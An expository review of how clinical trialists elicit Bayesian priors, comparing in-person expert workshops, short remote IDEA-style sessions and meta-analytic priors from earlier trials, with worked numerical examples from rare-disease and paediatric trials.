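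SHELF's developers give even more time to preparation. The page for SHELF's *e learning course* describes judging medians and quartiles as "difficult and unfamiliar tasks for most experts", who need time to do this reliably. Experts take the course, which lasts about two hours, before the workshop, where they receive further training. O'Hagan's *Probabilistic judgements e-learning* explains that many of the examples concern marine mammals because the course was funded by a project on how shipping and wind farms disturb them. Organisers can replace these with medical examples.

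O'Hagan traces the course to a failure at the European Food Safety Authority. The agency ran an elicitation by the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds without meeting, and emailed the experts detailed instructions. Their answers showed that they had not read the instructions or had not fully understood them. This is direct evidence against sending physicians a form and a manual, but weaker evidence for meeting in person, because a trainer on a video call could also have noticed the confusion.

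In 2014 O'Hagan ran a SHELF workshop for the UK Department of Health on long-term illness among people aged 85 and over. The five experts spent the morning on training, a practice elicitation and a review of a dossier of the relevant evidence. The dossier is meant to remind experts of older or less memorable studies. They started on the question itself at 14:15.

SHELF facilitators also have each expert test their range by imagining a report that the true value lies just outside it. If the expert would assume that somebody had made a mistake, the range is wide enough. Otherwise, the expert should widen it. The facilitator then announces the lowest and highest limits anyone in the group gave, and everyone may reconsider. The fitted curve normally depends only on the median and quartiles, so it matters little whether an expert takes "plausible" to mean 95% or 99%.

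Probability training explains subjective probability and common biases, and gives experts a practice question before the real ones. Calibration training is more demanding. Experts answer many questions with known answers and are told how often their ranges contained the correct answer. The MYPAN meeting and those modelled on it used only probability training.

### Two days and a jar of blocks

The MYPAN organisers wanted paediatric specialists who had seen, on average, at least one child with polyarteritis nodosa every two years, which is a lot for a disease that affects about one child in a million. They wrote to four professional networks and 81 clinics. Of the 25 eligible specialists who replied, 15 came to the meeting from across the European Union and Turkey. Four statisticians attended with them on both days.

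The meeting began with an overview of the disease and the treatment evidence, which included randomised trials only in adults. The statistician John Whitehead then introduced Bayesian reasoning, credible intervals and odds ratios. The practice task came next, and *Elicitation of expert prior opinion* describes it in detail. The facilitators briefly showed the physicians a glass jar of 60 small wooden blocks, some pink and some black. Each physician gave the proportion of pink blocks they thought most likely and a proportion they were 75% sure the true one exceeded, and software drew the matching curve. The facilitators tipped the blocks into a black bag, and four volunteers in turn drew five, announced how many were pink and put them back. A screen showed the posterior changing after the draws.

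Suppose a physician thought 50% most likely and was 75% sure that the true proportion was above 40%. The curve would then be roughly Beta(6, 6), which has the same weight as 12 draws. If 14 of the volunteers' 20 blocks were pink, the physician would see the curve change to Beta(20, 12), with a mean of 62.5%. The task used the same kind of question and similar software as the real elicitation, but on a subject where nobody in the room had a professional opinion.

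The physicians then answered four questions about the trial alone. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian prior elicitation*, a set of slides for a European Medicines Agency workshop, give the questions and the answers on which the group eventually settled:

| Question | Group's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the six-month remission rate on cyclophosphamide? | 70% |
| Which rate are you 75% sure that the true rate exceeds? | 50% |
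| What is the chance that the rate on mycophenolate is higher? | 30% |
| What is the chance that the rate on mycophenolate is more than 10 points lower? | 30% |

The first two answers give the curve for cyclophosphamide, Beta(3.6, 2.11). The last two imply a 40% chance that mycophenolate is worse by no more than 10 points. Because this puts a lot of probability in a narrow band, the group's opinion about how the drugs compared carried much more weight than its opinion about cyclophosphamide.

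After the one-to-one checks with a statistician, the physicians explained their answers to the whole group, starting with those whose answers were most extreme. Some had misread a question and corrected themselves, and others changed their minds after hearing a colleague. The facilitators used the mean and median answers as a starting point, and the group voted when it could not agree.

The statisticians could check the physicians' prior by showing them made-up trial data and asking whether they accepted the conclusions it led to. For example, if 14 of 20 children went into remission in each arm, the most likely remission rates would be 72% on cyclophosphamide and 70% on mycophenolate, with an 84% chance that mycophenolate was no more than 10 percentage points worse.

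The group's own answers imply a most likely remission rate of 65% on mycophenolate. The paper's headline figures, 74% for cyclophosphamide and 71% for mycophenolate, combine opinion and data, because the group reached them on the second day, after seeing results from a related trial mostly in adults.

### Ten consultants and an odds ratio

Other paediatric groups copied the MYPAN agenda. Ramanan, Hampson and colleagues (2019), in *Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases*, used it for a rare inflammatory bone disease and sent their experts a summary of the planned trial beforehand. Desai, Jaki and colleagues (2021), in *Prior elicitation of the efficacy and tolerability of Methotrexate and Mycophenolate Mofetil*, also used their meeting, on a childhood skin disease, to agree on how the trial would define its main outcome. This seems wise, because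 physicians need to agree on that definition before they can estimate a success rate.

The planned BARJDM trial will compare baricitinib with methotrexate in juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare inflammation of muscle and skin. Baricitinib is a newer drug that dampens immune signals, and methotrexate is the standard treatment. A conventional trial would need 416 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of success, but the investigators expect to recruit 30. In *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial*, Papadopoulou, Martin and colleagues (2024) report a two-day meeting in London in August 2023 with ten British consultants and two statisticians. Whitehead gave the talk again, and the meeting again used the jar of blocks.

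The questions about the new drug were different, however. The MYPAN physicians had compared two remission rates, while the BARJDM consultants had to state the probabilities that the odds ratio for success, baricitinib against methotrexate, exceeded 1 and exceeded 2. Bojke and colleagues advise against asking about ratios directly, and the consultants struggled. They gave realistic answers only after some practice, once they saw that the difference between their two answers was the probability they were giving to an odds ratio between 1 and 2.

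Papadopoulou and colleagues consider practice in Bayesian reasoning crucial. Their experience could equally be a reason to ask experts an easier question, and they accept that better wording may be possible.

The face-to-face format exposed a serious problem. When the statisticians converted the consultants' individual opinions into numbers of patients, the more precise opinions were equivalent to very large clinical studies, but no such studies of baricitinib exist in this disease. The group then agreed on a prior that was less certain than the individual priors.

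On the first day, the group put the most likely success rate at 23% on methotrexate and 41% on baricitinib. On the second day, the consultants discussed published reports on 176 children who had taken drugs in the same class as baricitinib, and their estimate for baricitinib rose to 55%. Their estimate for methotrexate, which they knew well, did not change.

But the weight of the prior fell from 30 patients to 22, although the group had just taken in more evidence. Papadopoulou and colleagues think the final figure reflects a realistic degree of uncertainty. The way the questions determine the curve could also explain the drop. The group's probabilities for an odds ratio above 1 and above 2 were 87% and 60% on the first day, and 90% and 70% on the second. The probability of an odds ratio between 1 and 2 therefore shrank from 27% to 20%, and a curve with less probability in that range has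 to be wider. If the group had put the chance of an odds ratio above 2 at 66% instead of 70% on the second day, the weight would have stayed at about 30 patients. Ten physicians probably can't tell a 66% chance from a 70% one, with or without training.

### Seven drugs in one day

Perianal fistulizing Crohn's disease is a bowel disease in which abnormal channels open to the skin around the anus. Most of the drugs gastroenterologists use for it have no dedicated trial. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* (Noor, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held in London in November 2024 to elicit priors for placebo and seven treatment options. Eleven of the twelve gastroenterologists invited attended, along with five statisticians.

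To fit this into one day, the organisers had the experts do part of the training at home. They watched a short video, tried the software and completed the questionnaire, and the statisticians studied their answers beforehand. At the workshop, after more training, each expert went through their answers with a statistician. The experts started with intravenous infliximab, the drug they knew best, and covered the other six in random order so that practice or tiredness would not always affect the same drug. They were not allowed to discuss their answers with each other until these interviews were over, and then they compared their curves and agreed on a consensus for each treatment.

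Some experts changed their answers because they had misread a question, and others because they now understood the curves better. So the video and questionnaire had not been enough, which supports having experts talk with a statistician.

The three meetings produced these priors. The rates are the most likely values for MYPAN and BARJDM, and averages for Crohn's disease.

| | MYPAN | BARJDM | Perianal Crohn's disease |
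|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and statisticians | 15 and 4 | 10 and 2 | 11 and 5 |
| Length | 2 days | 2 days | 1 day, plus work at home |
| Rate on the comparison treatment | 74% (cyclophosphamide) | 23% (methotrexate) | 22% (placebo) |
| Rate on the treatment of interest | 71% (mycophenolate) | 55% (baricitinib) | 58% (intravenous infliximab), 24% to 53% for the other six |
| 90% interval for that treatment | 45% to 85% | 18% to 86% | 9% to 96% (intravenous infliximab) |

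The consensus on infliximab's effect was the least certain of the seven, although the organisers had expected the experts to be surest about it and it is the only one of the drugs with an adequately powered trial of its own in this condition. The curve for the log-odds ratio, on which zero means no difference from placebo, has a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 2.20. That implies a 19% chance that infliximab works less well than placebo. It is hard to believe that eleven gastroenterologists who use infliximab think the chance is that high.

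The form of the questions may again be the cause. The workshop adapted the MYPAN method, in which two answers determine the curve for the treatment effect. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a drug beats placebo and 70% sure that it at least doubles the odds of remission. The only normal distribution that fits both answers has a mean of 1.84 and a standard deviation of 2.19, almost the same as the consensus for infliximab. If the expert had said 95% instead of 80%, the standard deviation would have been 0.62. An expert who is almost certain that the drug beats placebo, but says 80% out of caution, therefore ends up with a prior that carries hardly any information.

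Apparently neither the training nor the five statisticians prevented this. Asking directly whether infliximab really has a one-in-five chance of being worse than placebo would probably have done so.

Researchers also misinterpret odds ratios in published papers. The consensus for the drug upadacitinib was that the odds of remission are about three times those on placebo, which Noor and colleagues take to mean that remission is about three times more likely. If the remission rate on placebo is 22%, tripling the odds gives a rate of about 46%, roughly double.

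### What the meetings cost

MYPAN took 30 days of specialists' time and BARJDM took 20, not counting travel, preparation or the statisticians' time. For MYPAN, that time seems well spent, because the prior had more influence on the comparison between the drugs than the data that 30 to 40 hospitals would need about four years to collect. But this holds only if the quality of the physicians' opinions justified giving them that much influence, which the meeting could not establish.

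It is less clear whether the Crohn's workshop was worth the effort. In Noor and colleagues' illustrations, the upadacitinib prior would carry the same weight as 5 or 22 patients, depending on how variable the trial's results are. They describe the process as relatively intense, with work before and after the meeting, which is partly why they included only experts from the United Kingdom.

Travel also affects who takes part. For logistical reasons, 10 of the 25 eligible specialists who wanted to join the MYPAN meeting could not attend, nor could 6 of the 16 who wanted to join BARJDM's. In a panel of 10 or 15, the absence of a few sceptics could change the consensus. The MYPAN team accepted that its volunteers might not represent the specialists who had not come forward, and Hampson and colleagues list the choice of experts among the contentious issues that remain.

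Experts' enthusiasm for the trial may also bias their opinions. Bojke and colleagues recommend recording conflicts of interest and choosing experts who have a range of viewpoints and had no part in developing the exercise. One of the 15 MYPAN experts had helped to test the software, whereas the two clinicians who tested BARJDM's software gave no opinions at the meeting. Even with such precautions, physicians who spend two days helping to design a trial probably think better of the new drug than their colleagues do.

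Organisers can reduce travel by interviewing experts at a conference the experts are already attending. ODYSSEY, a trial of HIV treatment in children, needed opinions from several countries. Its statisticians preferred to meet the experts in person because people find elicitation difficult and a facilitator can answer questions. *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials* reports that they held the interviews alongside an international research network's meeting in May 2019. One interviewer saw twelve experts individually and telephoned a thirteenth. This saves experts a special trip, but it depends on a suitable conference taking place at the right time.

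## The case for short remote workshops

Video calls remove the need to travel. Lan and colleagues used them for BIPED, the bronchiolitis trial, while the pandemic still restricted travel, and Jiang and colleagues reused the format for croup in April 2024. The two teams share several members, including the statistician Anna Heath. Each physician did some reading and then attended a 90-minute live session, compared with two days for the MYPAN and BARJDM specialists.

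### Why 90 minutes, and why live

Lan and colleagues estimate the total time at about three hours per physician, half for the session and half for the reading. Emergency physicians work shifts, and the researchers believe that asking for so little time was key to recruiting people who still treat patients.

They also wanted physicians from several countries, because treatment of bronchiolitis varies widely. Guidelines mostly recommend only fluids and oxygen, but many emergency departments also give drugs. The odds that an infant receives a drug are 11.5 times as high in Canada as in Australia and New Zealand, and 6.8 times as high in the United States. Physicians from a single country might share local habits, and the trial has to convince people with different habits.

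Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that age, experience and publications are poor guides to who will judge well, and that a group almost always does at least as well as its best-regarded member. If that holds for physicians, a trial gains little by flying in the most eminent specialists, which is another reason to recruit widely.

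Email would be cheaper than a remote workshop, and nobody would have to agree on a time. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested it in *EXPLICIT* with 18 general practitioners in the United Kingdom, who estimated how many of 100 patients with alcohol-related fatty liver would stop or cut down their drinking. The researchers randomly assigned them to complete the same spreadsheet with a facilitator present or alone by email. All eight in the face-to-face group finished. Seven of the ten in the email group did, after three to eleven reminders over six weeks. If the format made no difference, all three dropouts would still be in the email group about 15% of the time, so the difference in completion is weak evidence against email. The need for reminders is a clearer drawback. One of the three dropouts had trouble stating probabilities, and a facilitator might have helped.

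Grigore and colleagues suggested that a facilitator could help by phone or video. Morgan and colleagues prefer meeting in person but think video calls could help when experts are scattered. A conference abstract, *Enhancing Expert Elicitation in Health Technology Assessment* (2024), compares the options more directly. Its researchers adapted SHELF to estimate long-term survival in one online workshop with six experts and one face-to-face workshop with five others, and ran an online survey on a different topic. They judged the online workshop as effective as the face-to-face one, and found the survey answers too varied to support firm conclusions. Their judgement of the workshops is weak evidence about accuracy because it was the organisers' own impression and the two workshops had different experts.

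The same abstract weakens the argument that physicians are hard to get. Clinicians responded so readily that the organisers held two workshops instead of one, and they concluded that expert availability may be less of an obstacle than the literature claims. Turnout at the trial exercises doesn't clearly favour short sessions either:

| Exercise | Format | Asked or volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
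| Perianal Crohn's disease | One day in person, plus work at home | 12 asked | 11 (92%) |
| BARJDM | Two days in person | 16 volunteered | 10 (63%) |
| MYPAN | Two days in person | 25 volunteered | 15 (60%) |
| Bronchiolitis | 90 minutes by video | 25 asked | 15 (60%) |
| Croup | 90 minutes by video | 33 asked | 12 (36%) |

The MYPAN and BARJDM figures overstate how willing specialists were to attend, because they count only those who had already said they wanted to come. The Crohn's workshop is a fairer comparison. Nearly everyone there gave up a day to attend, although they all worked in one country. Even a short meeting has to be held at a set time, and the croup physicians who declined were on holiday, had scheduling conflicts or lived too many time zones away.

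### The protocol and how the trials changed it

Both workshops follow the outline of the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Researchers developed it for Australian biosecurity decisions, then refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Experts answer alone, see each other's answers without names, discuss why they differ, and answer alone again. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. An analyst then combines the second answers with a formula. Lan and colleagues described their method as an adaptation of SHELF that closely matches IDEA. They dropped the consensus step that usually ends a SHELF meeting.

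Jiang and colleagues call the protocol validated, which is fair for the forecasting tasks on which researchers tested it. A Bayesian trial, however, needs a probability distribution. Hemming and colleagues say the standard version is meant to produce a best estimate with limits and was not designed to produce a distribution on its own. When they wrote, nobody had tested a standard way of fitting curves to the answers.

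The trial teams also changed several steps:

| Step | IDEA guide | Bronchiolitis | Croup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background evidence | After the first answers | One week before | Before the workshop |
| Practice | Questions whose answers become known | Example on the web tool | Example on the web tool |
| Confidence in the range | Each expert states it, from 50% to 100% | Software assumed 95% | Software assumed 95% |
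| Combining | Average the experts' limits and best guesses | Average their curves, equal weights | Average their joint curves, equal weights |

The change to the last step is probably an improvement, because Hemming and colleagues cite two large studies in which averaging the limits performed worse than averaging fitted curves.

Giving physicians the evidence before their first answers is harder to defend. Hemming and colleagues hold it back because experts may anchor on whatever numbers they have just read. Some elicitation researchers cited by Morgan and colleagues also worry that experts will treat the exercise as a test in which they have to match the published results. The croup physicians had received a trial that reported return rates for the same two doses. Their first answers may therefore have come partly from memory of that paper, so any later agreement between the prior and the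 paper is less reassuring. But a 90-minute session leaves no time to read papers between rounds.

### The bronchiolitis workshops

BIPED compares inhaled epinephrine plus oral dexamethasone with placebo in infants, and its main outcome is hospital admission within seven days. Lan and colleagues invited 25 emergency physicians, excluding anyone closely involved in the trial. Nine from North America and six from Australia and New Zealand took part. The team had rehearsed the session three times among themselves.

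The physicians received five papers a week ahead. One described an earlier elicitation, for a trial of whole blood in trauma patients, to show them what the exercise involved. The other four were about treating bronchiolitis, and one of these reported a trial in which the combination cut admissions by about a third. That trial's lead author, Amy Plint, belongs to the BIPED team and was one of the five facilitators. The plots of answers were anonymous, but a physician who doubted the treatment may still have had to explain those doubts to the person who had found the benefit.

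The three Zoom sessions had five, four and six physicians, and each had three facilitators. The facilitators followed a script that began with an introduction to Bayesian statistics, probability and the trial, and then an example on the web tool. Each physician entered three numbers for supportive care and three for the drug combination. A facilitator showed everyone's answers as boxplots and asked the group to explain the differences. The physicians then answered again, usually with less certainty about how much the drugs help, and the statisticians pooled these second answers with equal weights.

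Lan and colleagues found scheduling the hardest part, and recommend inviting more experts than needed. Because they ran several sessions, the 15 physicians were never on one call and could not agree on a consensus prior. The researchers also say the fixed 90 minutes limited the time for elicitation theory and calibration exercises, which may have lowered the quality of the prior and ruled out other ways of pooling. Cooke's Classical Method, for instance, would have needed time for seed questions.

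### The croup workshops

The croup team wanted 10 to 15 experts and excluded anyone who had worked on the trial or written a study favouring either dose. The twelve participants joined sessions of six, three and three. They had two papers to read in advance: the trial already mentioned and a meta-analysis.

Jiang and colleagues published the full script of the session with their preprint. After introductions and an explanation of why the trial would use Bayesian methods, the facilitator demonstrated the web tool with a non-medical example, estimating how many of 100 mobile app users who get a daily email notification will unsubscribe within a week. The facilitator reasoned aloud, chose 1 as the lowest plausible number, 40 as the highest and 7 as the most likely, and showed how to submit them. The physicians watched but did not practice, so nobody knew whether they could do it themselves until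 they reached the real question.

The facilitator's example gave 7 as the most likely value, with a range of 1 to 40. The closest beta curve is roughly Beta(1.6, 9.4), which has a mean of about 15, twice the most likely value, because the long upper tail pulls the mean up. The script doesn't warn about this, although the same thing can happen when a physician gives a wide range for a rare outcome.

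The physicians then had eight minutes for the first round, in which they had to read two questions, choose three values for each, check the curves, and copy the values onto a separate page with an identification number. After a short break, they saw the boxplots and had 15 minutes to discuss them. The facilitators wrote discussion prompts after the first session, so only the two smaller groups had them. The prompts covered what information the physicians had used, what might have made some people less certain than others, and, for anyone willing to say which answer was theirs, why it differed. In the second round, the physicians answered the same two questions again, and their answers generally varied less than in the first.

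Some of the wording was loose. The case described a boy with "mild to moderate croup", but the questions asked about 100 similar patients with mild croup. The question about the lower dose also said that the physician had chosen it because of clinical guidelines "and some pilot work", which hints that the lower dose does well. A physician on a live call can ask about the difference in severity, but the hint is more worrying because people rarely notice when a hint has influenced them.

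### What the sessions left out

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain subjective probability or the common biases in judging it, although many frameworks recommend doing so. They attribute this to the length of the workshop. They also acknowledge that they did not ask the physicians whether they felt adequately trained.

Lack of time may not be the whole explanation. If the second round also took eight minutes, answering and discussion took about half an hour of the 90 minutes. Much of the rest went on consent, introductions, a break and software instructions, so ten minutes on overconfidence might have fitted. Each session had three or four facilitators, and two sessions had only three physicians. Each physician in those two sessions could have talked privately with a facilitator, as in the Crohn's workshop, where such talks uncovered misread questions.

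The in-person meetings had far more time for this. *Bayesian trial of adalimumab versus secukinumab for children with juvenile idiopathic arthritis* gives the agenda of a two-day meeting in London in October 2023 about a trial for an eye inflammation that accompanies childhood arthritis. The introduction to Bayesian methods took 105 minutes, longer than an entire croup session. The group discussion took 75 minutes, and the whole agenda took about six and a half hours.

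The croup script's most consequential omission is probably that it never defines "plausible", although the software treated the two plausible values as the ends of a 95% interval. The physicians reconsidered how to interpret these values during the discussion, so at least some of them had probably read the word differently in the first round. They could correct their answers in the second round, but three separate groups may have settled on three different meanings. Such differences would matter because the weight of the prior depends heavily on the confidence level attached to the range.

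The IDEA guide has a simple remedy, which neither trial used. After giving the range and best guess, each expert says how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The analyst then rescales every range to the same confidence level. For example, if a physician gives 2 to 11 with a best guess of 5 and is 70% confident, the analyst converts this to a 90% range by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70. The lower distance grows from 3 to 3.9 and the upper from 6 to 7.7, giving a range of roughly 1 to 13. The rule is crude, because real probability curves need more stretching in the tails, and Hemming and colleagues use it mainly to make ranges comparable for the discussion. They also report that people were less overconfident when they had to state their confidence level.

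Jiang and colleagues do not know why physicians changed their answers after the discussion, so they recommend that future workshops record each expert's reasons in the second round. Some physicians may have learned something, and others may have gone along with the group. In a session of three, a physician may feel a good deal of pressure when the other two agree, even if the boxplots hide who gave each answer.

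The lack of training may have mattered less for these physicians than for most. Eleven of the twelve had some training in statistics and ten in trial methods, probably because the team recruited mainly through research networks. Their background helps the quality of the answers, but it makes the panel less typical of the physicians who will have to act on the trial's results.

### How broad the panels were

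The croup team invited five Australians and four New Zealanders, but none took part, which left a panel of eight Canadians and four Americans. The last session began at noon Eastern time on 16 April 2024, which was 2 a.m. in Sydney and 4 a.m. in Auckland. Repeating a workshop helps people in distant time zones only if some of the sessions fall in their daytime.

BIPED did better, with six of its 15 physicians from Australia and New Zealand. Two of its three sessions mixed them with North Americans, and the third had only North Americans. The pooled opinions of the two regions were similar, so a panel without Australasians might have produced much the same prior for that trial. Assuming the same for croup would be risky, because access to family doctors affects return visits and differs between health systems.

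Recruiting physicians from many countries also doesn't ensure that they have experience with the treatment. Only two of the croup physicians had prescribed the lower dose in the past year. Five of the BIPED physicians, four of them in North America, had used epinephrine and dexamethasone together for bronchiolitis, but none was using the combination at the time. Both panels knew the standard treatment well, but for the other treatment they were mostly extrapolating or relying on the papers.

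### Remote sessions with more training

A remote elicitation can also be longer. Watts, Hamoodi and colleagues (2026), in *Pain score distribution*, elicited opinions about two kinds of elbow replacement from seven surgeons in Belgium, Finland, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, entirely over Zoom. Each surgeon first had a private session with a facilitator, which began with a practice elicitation on an unrelated topic. The facilitator used the practice to point out common errors, such as ranges that were too narrow. All seven then met and reached a consensus. The group had far less trouble with time zones than the croup team, since the five countries are at most two hours apart.

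Watts and colleagues had also pointed the surgeons to the SHELF online course. All seven read the written guide, but only one opened the course. Morgan and colleagues likewise complain that nobody can check whether experts have engaged with material sent out in advance. This is a problem for the short workshops, which rely on homework for half of each physician's time, but a practice question during the call reaches everyone.

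Members of the croup team have since added to their advice. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) still prefer live video sessions, citing the high engagement they saw in both trials, and consider 15 minutes enough to discuss two quantities. But they now recommend a practice question, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, an explanation of credible intervals, and the IDEA question about confidence. They also suggest showing physicians how many patients' data their answers are equivalent to. These additions would supply most of what was missing in 2024, though their outline for the introduction still has no review of biases.

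The primer rejects SHELF for rare diseases partly on the grounds that reaching a consensus requires a face-to-face meeting. The elbow surgeons reached one on Zoom, so trial teams can probably train their experts and bring them to a consensus remotely, if the experts are willing to spend more than 90 minutes.

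## The case for building the prior from published trials

Outsiders can read that a croup physician put the return rate at 6%, but they cannot check the reasons for that estimate, whether the physician answered by video or in a meeting room. Some researchers therefore want priors to rest on documented data that anyone can look up, recalculate and dispute. *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, a September 2026 review, argues that the empirical literature, rather than the opinions of whichever experts happen to be available, should justify an informative prior. An expert also proposed basing the croup prior on the published meta-analysis.

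Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, welcome the FDA's description of a prior as information from before the study rather than subjective belief. They ask trialists to state the prior clearly and let readers assess its influence on the result. An elicited prior can meet both requirements and still rest on judgements nobody else can examine. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) treats priors from earlier trials as the less controversial kind, provided those trials resemble the new one.

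### From earlier trials to a prior

A meta-analytic prior treats the new trial as one of a group of similar trials. The drug's true effect can differ from trial to trial because patients and hospitals differ. Statisticians call the average of these true effects μ and their standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, the drug works equally well everywhere and the old trials apply fully to the new one. The larger τ is, the less the old trials help predict the drug's effect in the new one.

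Suppose three earlier trials, each with 200 patients, compared relapses on a new drug and the standard one. Their odds ratios were 0.41, 0.61 and 0.90, all favouring the new drug. Statisticians work with the logarithms, here −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, because halving and doubling the odds are equally far from zero on that scale. Each logarithm has a standard error of 0.3, which is about right for a trial of this size if 40% of patients on the standard drug relapse.

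1. Estimate τ. Even if the drug worked equally well everywhere, chance would make the results vary, with a variance of about 0.09 (0.3²). The actual variance of the three results is 0.16. The excess of 0.07 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.26.
2. Estimate μ. The trials are equally precise, so the pooled mean is their plain average, −0.5, which is an odds ratio of 0.61. If the trials differed in precision, each would get a weight of 1/(its squared standard error + τ²).
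3. Find the uncertainty in μ. Its squared standard error is (0.09 + 0.07)/3, or 0.053.
4. Predict the effect in a new trial. The variance of the prediction is τ² plus the squared standard error of μ, so 0.07 + 0.053 = 0.123, and the standard deviation is 0.35.

The prior for the new trial is therefore a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.35, which gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.30 to 1.21. The usual meta-analysis would report a narrower interval, 0.39 to 0.95, because it covers only μ, the average effect. Using that interval as the prior would overstate what the old trials imply about the new one, which will measure the effect in its own hospitals.

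The three trials enrolled 600 patients, but the prior carries only as much information as about 150. With a between-trial standard deviation (τ) of 0.26, a hundred more trials could not raise that number above about 260, because they would estimate the average effect more precisely but the effect in the next trial could still differ from that average by just as much.

The same method works for the outcome rate in a single arm. In *bayprior*, which describes software for building and checking priors, Penn (2026) combines three historical control arms into a prior centred at 30%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 45%.

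### How poorly three trials determine τ

The weakest step is the estimate of τ. Here is the same calculation with the result of the last trial moved by 0.2 in either direction, less than one standard error:

| Log odds ratio in the last trial | Estimated τ | Standard deviation of the prior | Patients the prior counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.06 | 0.19 | about 530 |
| −0.1 | 0.26 | 0.35 | about 150 |
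| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | about 70 |

Chance could easily produce any of these rows, yet the prior in the top row has more than seven times the weight of the bottom one. In the original example, a standard 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to about 2.5. The prior would carry the weight of all 600 patients if τ were 0, and of about two patients if τ were 2.5.

A statistician with few trials has to bring in a judgement about τ from somewhere else. This is clearest when there is only one earlier study. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (Röver and Friede, 2025) examines this case. One study gives no information about how much studies differ, so the statistician's assumption about τ passes unchanged into the prior. The variance of the prior is then s² + 2τ², where s is the standard error of the old study. One τ² allows for the old study's distance from the average,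 and the other for the new study's.

One example is a trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, an inherited kidney disease. The randomised trial enrolled only 20 children, but the investigators also had observational data on 70 patients, which gave a hazard ratio (the rate of disease progression on ramipril divided by the rate without it) of 0.53. They assumed that τ, the between-study standard deviation, was probably below 1, with smaller values more likely. Under this assumption, the data on 70 patients amounted to a prior worth about 26 patients. The trial alone gave a hazard ratio of 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.12–2.20. Adding the prior narrowed the interval to 0.19–1.39. The gain in precision was equivalent to adding 24 children to the trial of 20.

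The prior was worth about 46 patients when Röver and Friede halved the scale of the assumption about τ, and 13 when they doubled it. The 95% range around the centre of the prior was a factor of 3.1 in each direction with the halved scale and a factor of 24 with the doubled scale. They found that the exact shape of the assumption mattered much less, as long as its median stayed the same.

A bigger earlier study doesn't remove the problem. Under the same formula and the Alport assumption about τ, TOPCAT, a heart failure trial with 3,445 patients, would yield a prior with a standard deviation of 0.71, hardly narrower than the 0.84 from 70 Alport patients. A heart failure researcher would presumably assume a smaller τ for a new trial of the same drug in similar patients, but that too is a judgement. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance*, a comparison of these methods,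 found that priors from earlier data, together with an assumption about τ, can determine the conclusion regardless of the new patients' results.

### Borrowing from thousands of older trials

Data on how much trials have differed in the past can help guide that judgement. In *Empirical Prior Distributions for Bayesian Meta-Analyses*, Bartoš, Otte and colleagues (2023) estimated μ and τ in nearly 12,000 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes from the Cochrane database, the largest collection of systematic reviews in medicine. They then fitted curves to the estimates, both overall and by field.

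For acute respiratory infections, the field closest to croup, their curve for τ has a median of about 0.33 on the log odds ratio scale, and half of its probability lies between 0.20 and 0.62. Using the median in the worked example would cut the weight of the prior from about 150 patients to about 100. A full Bayesian analysis would instead update the whole curve with the three trials and average over the result.

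Published trials also supply a prior for μ, the average effect. This prior is centred on no effect, and for acute respiratory infections it implies that about half of all average effects have odds ratios between 0.69 and 1.44. Its width varies a lot by field, and the prior for oral health is up to six times wider than the prior for heart conditions.

The effect of these priors is easiest to see when there is very little data. Two trials compared honey with no treatment for children's coughs and counted cases of nervousness, insomnia or hyperactivity. There were 7 cases among 75 children who took honey and none among 79 who did not. The conventional meta-analysis gave an odds ratio of 9.40, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 76.20. With the respiratory priors, and assuming that honey has some effect, the estimate fell to 4.25, with an interval from 0.80 to 18.20. This looks like an improvement,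 because an odds ratio above 9 for honey is hard to believe. But the posterior interval for τ, 0.10 to 3.13, was nearly the same as the prior interval, 0.09 to 3.0. The two trials had added almost nothing about τ, so its estimate came almost entirely from the Cochrane database.

There are a few reasons to be cautious about using these curves for a prior. Bartoš and colleagues fitted them only to meta-analyses with at least ten results, so they leave out the little-studied questions for which trialists most need a prior. The curve for τ also leaves out meta-analyses in which the estimated spread was practically zero, so on its own it overstates how much trials usually differ. It describes the spread of treatment effects, but a prior for the return rate in one arm, which is what the croup physicians supplied, needs the spread of rates between hospitals, and that could be much larger.

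A large collection of past trials can also help correct for exaggeration in published results. van Zwet, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesians moving from defense to offense*, examined 23,551 randomised trials from the same database and estimated that most had far less power to detect the true effect than the 80% or 90% their planners aimed for. Statistically significant results therefore tend to overestimate the effect. In the worked example, a trial of 200 patients needs a log odds ratio beyond about −0.59 to reach significance. If the true value is −0.3, every significant trial in the drug's favour overstates the effect by a factor of about two or more. A meta-analytic prior built from a few such trials will be centred on too large an effect, and widening it to allow for τ doesn't move the centre. Shrinking μ towards zero with a Cochrane-based prior does help, though it corrects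 only for the typical amount of exaggeration.

### Adding a vague component

Statisticians can also prepare for old data that turn out not to fit the new trial by using a robust mixture, which gives most of the probability to the informative prior and the rest to a vague one that allows almost any value. In one example, Penn gives the vague prior 20%.

Suppose trialists give 80% of the weight to the Beta(6, 94) prior for the croup return rate and 20% to a flat prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If 10 of 100 children in the trial return, that count has a probability of 4.7% under the informative prior and about 1% under the flat one. Multiplying these probabilities by the starting weights gives 0.037 and 0.002, so the informative prior ends up with 95% of the weight. If 20 children return instead, its weight drops to 17%, because that count is very unlikely under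 the informative prior.

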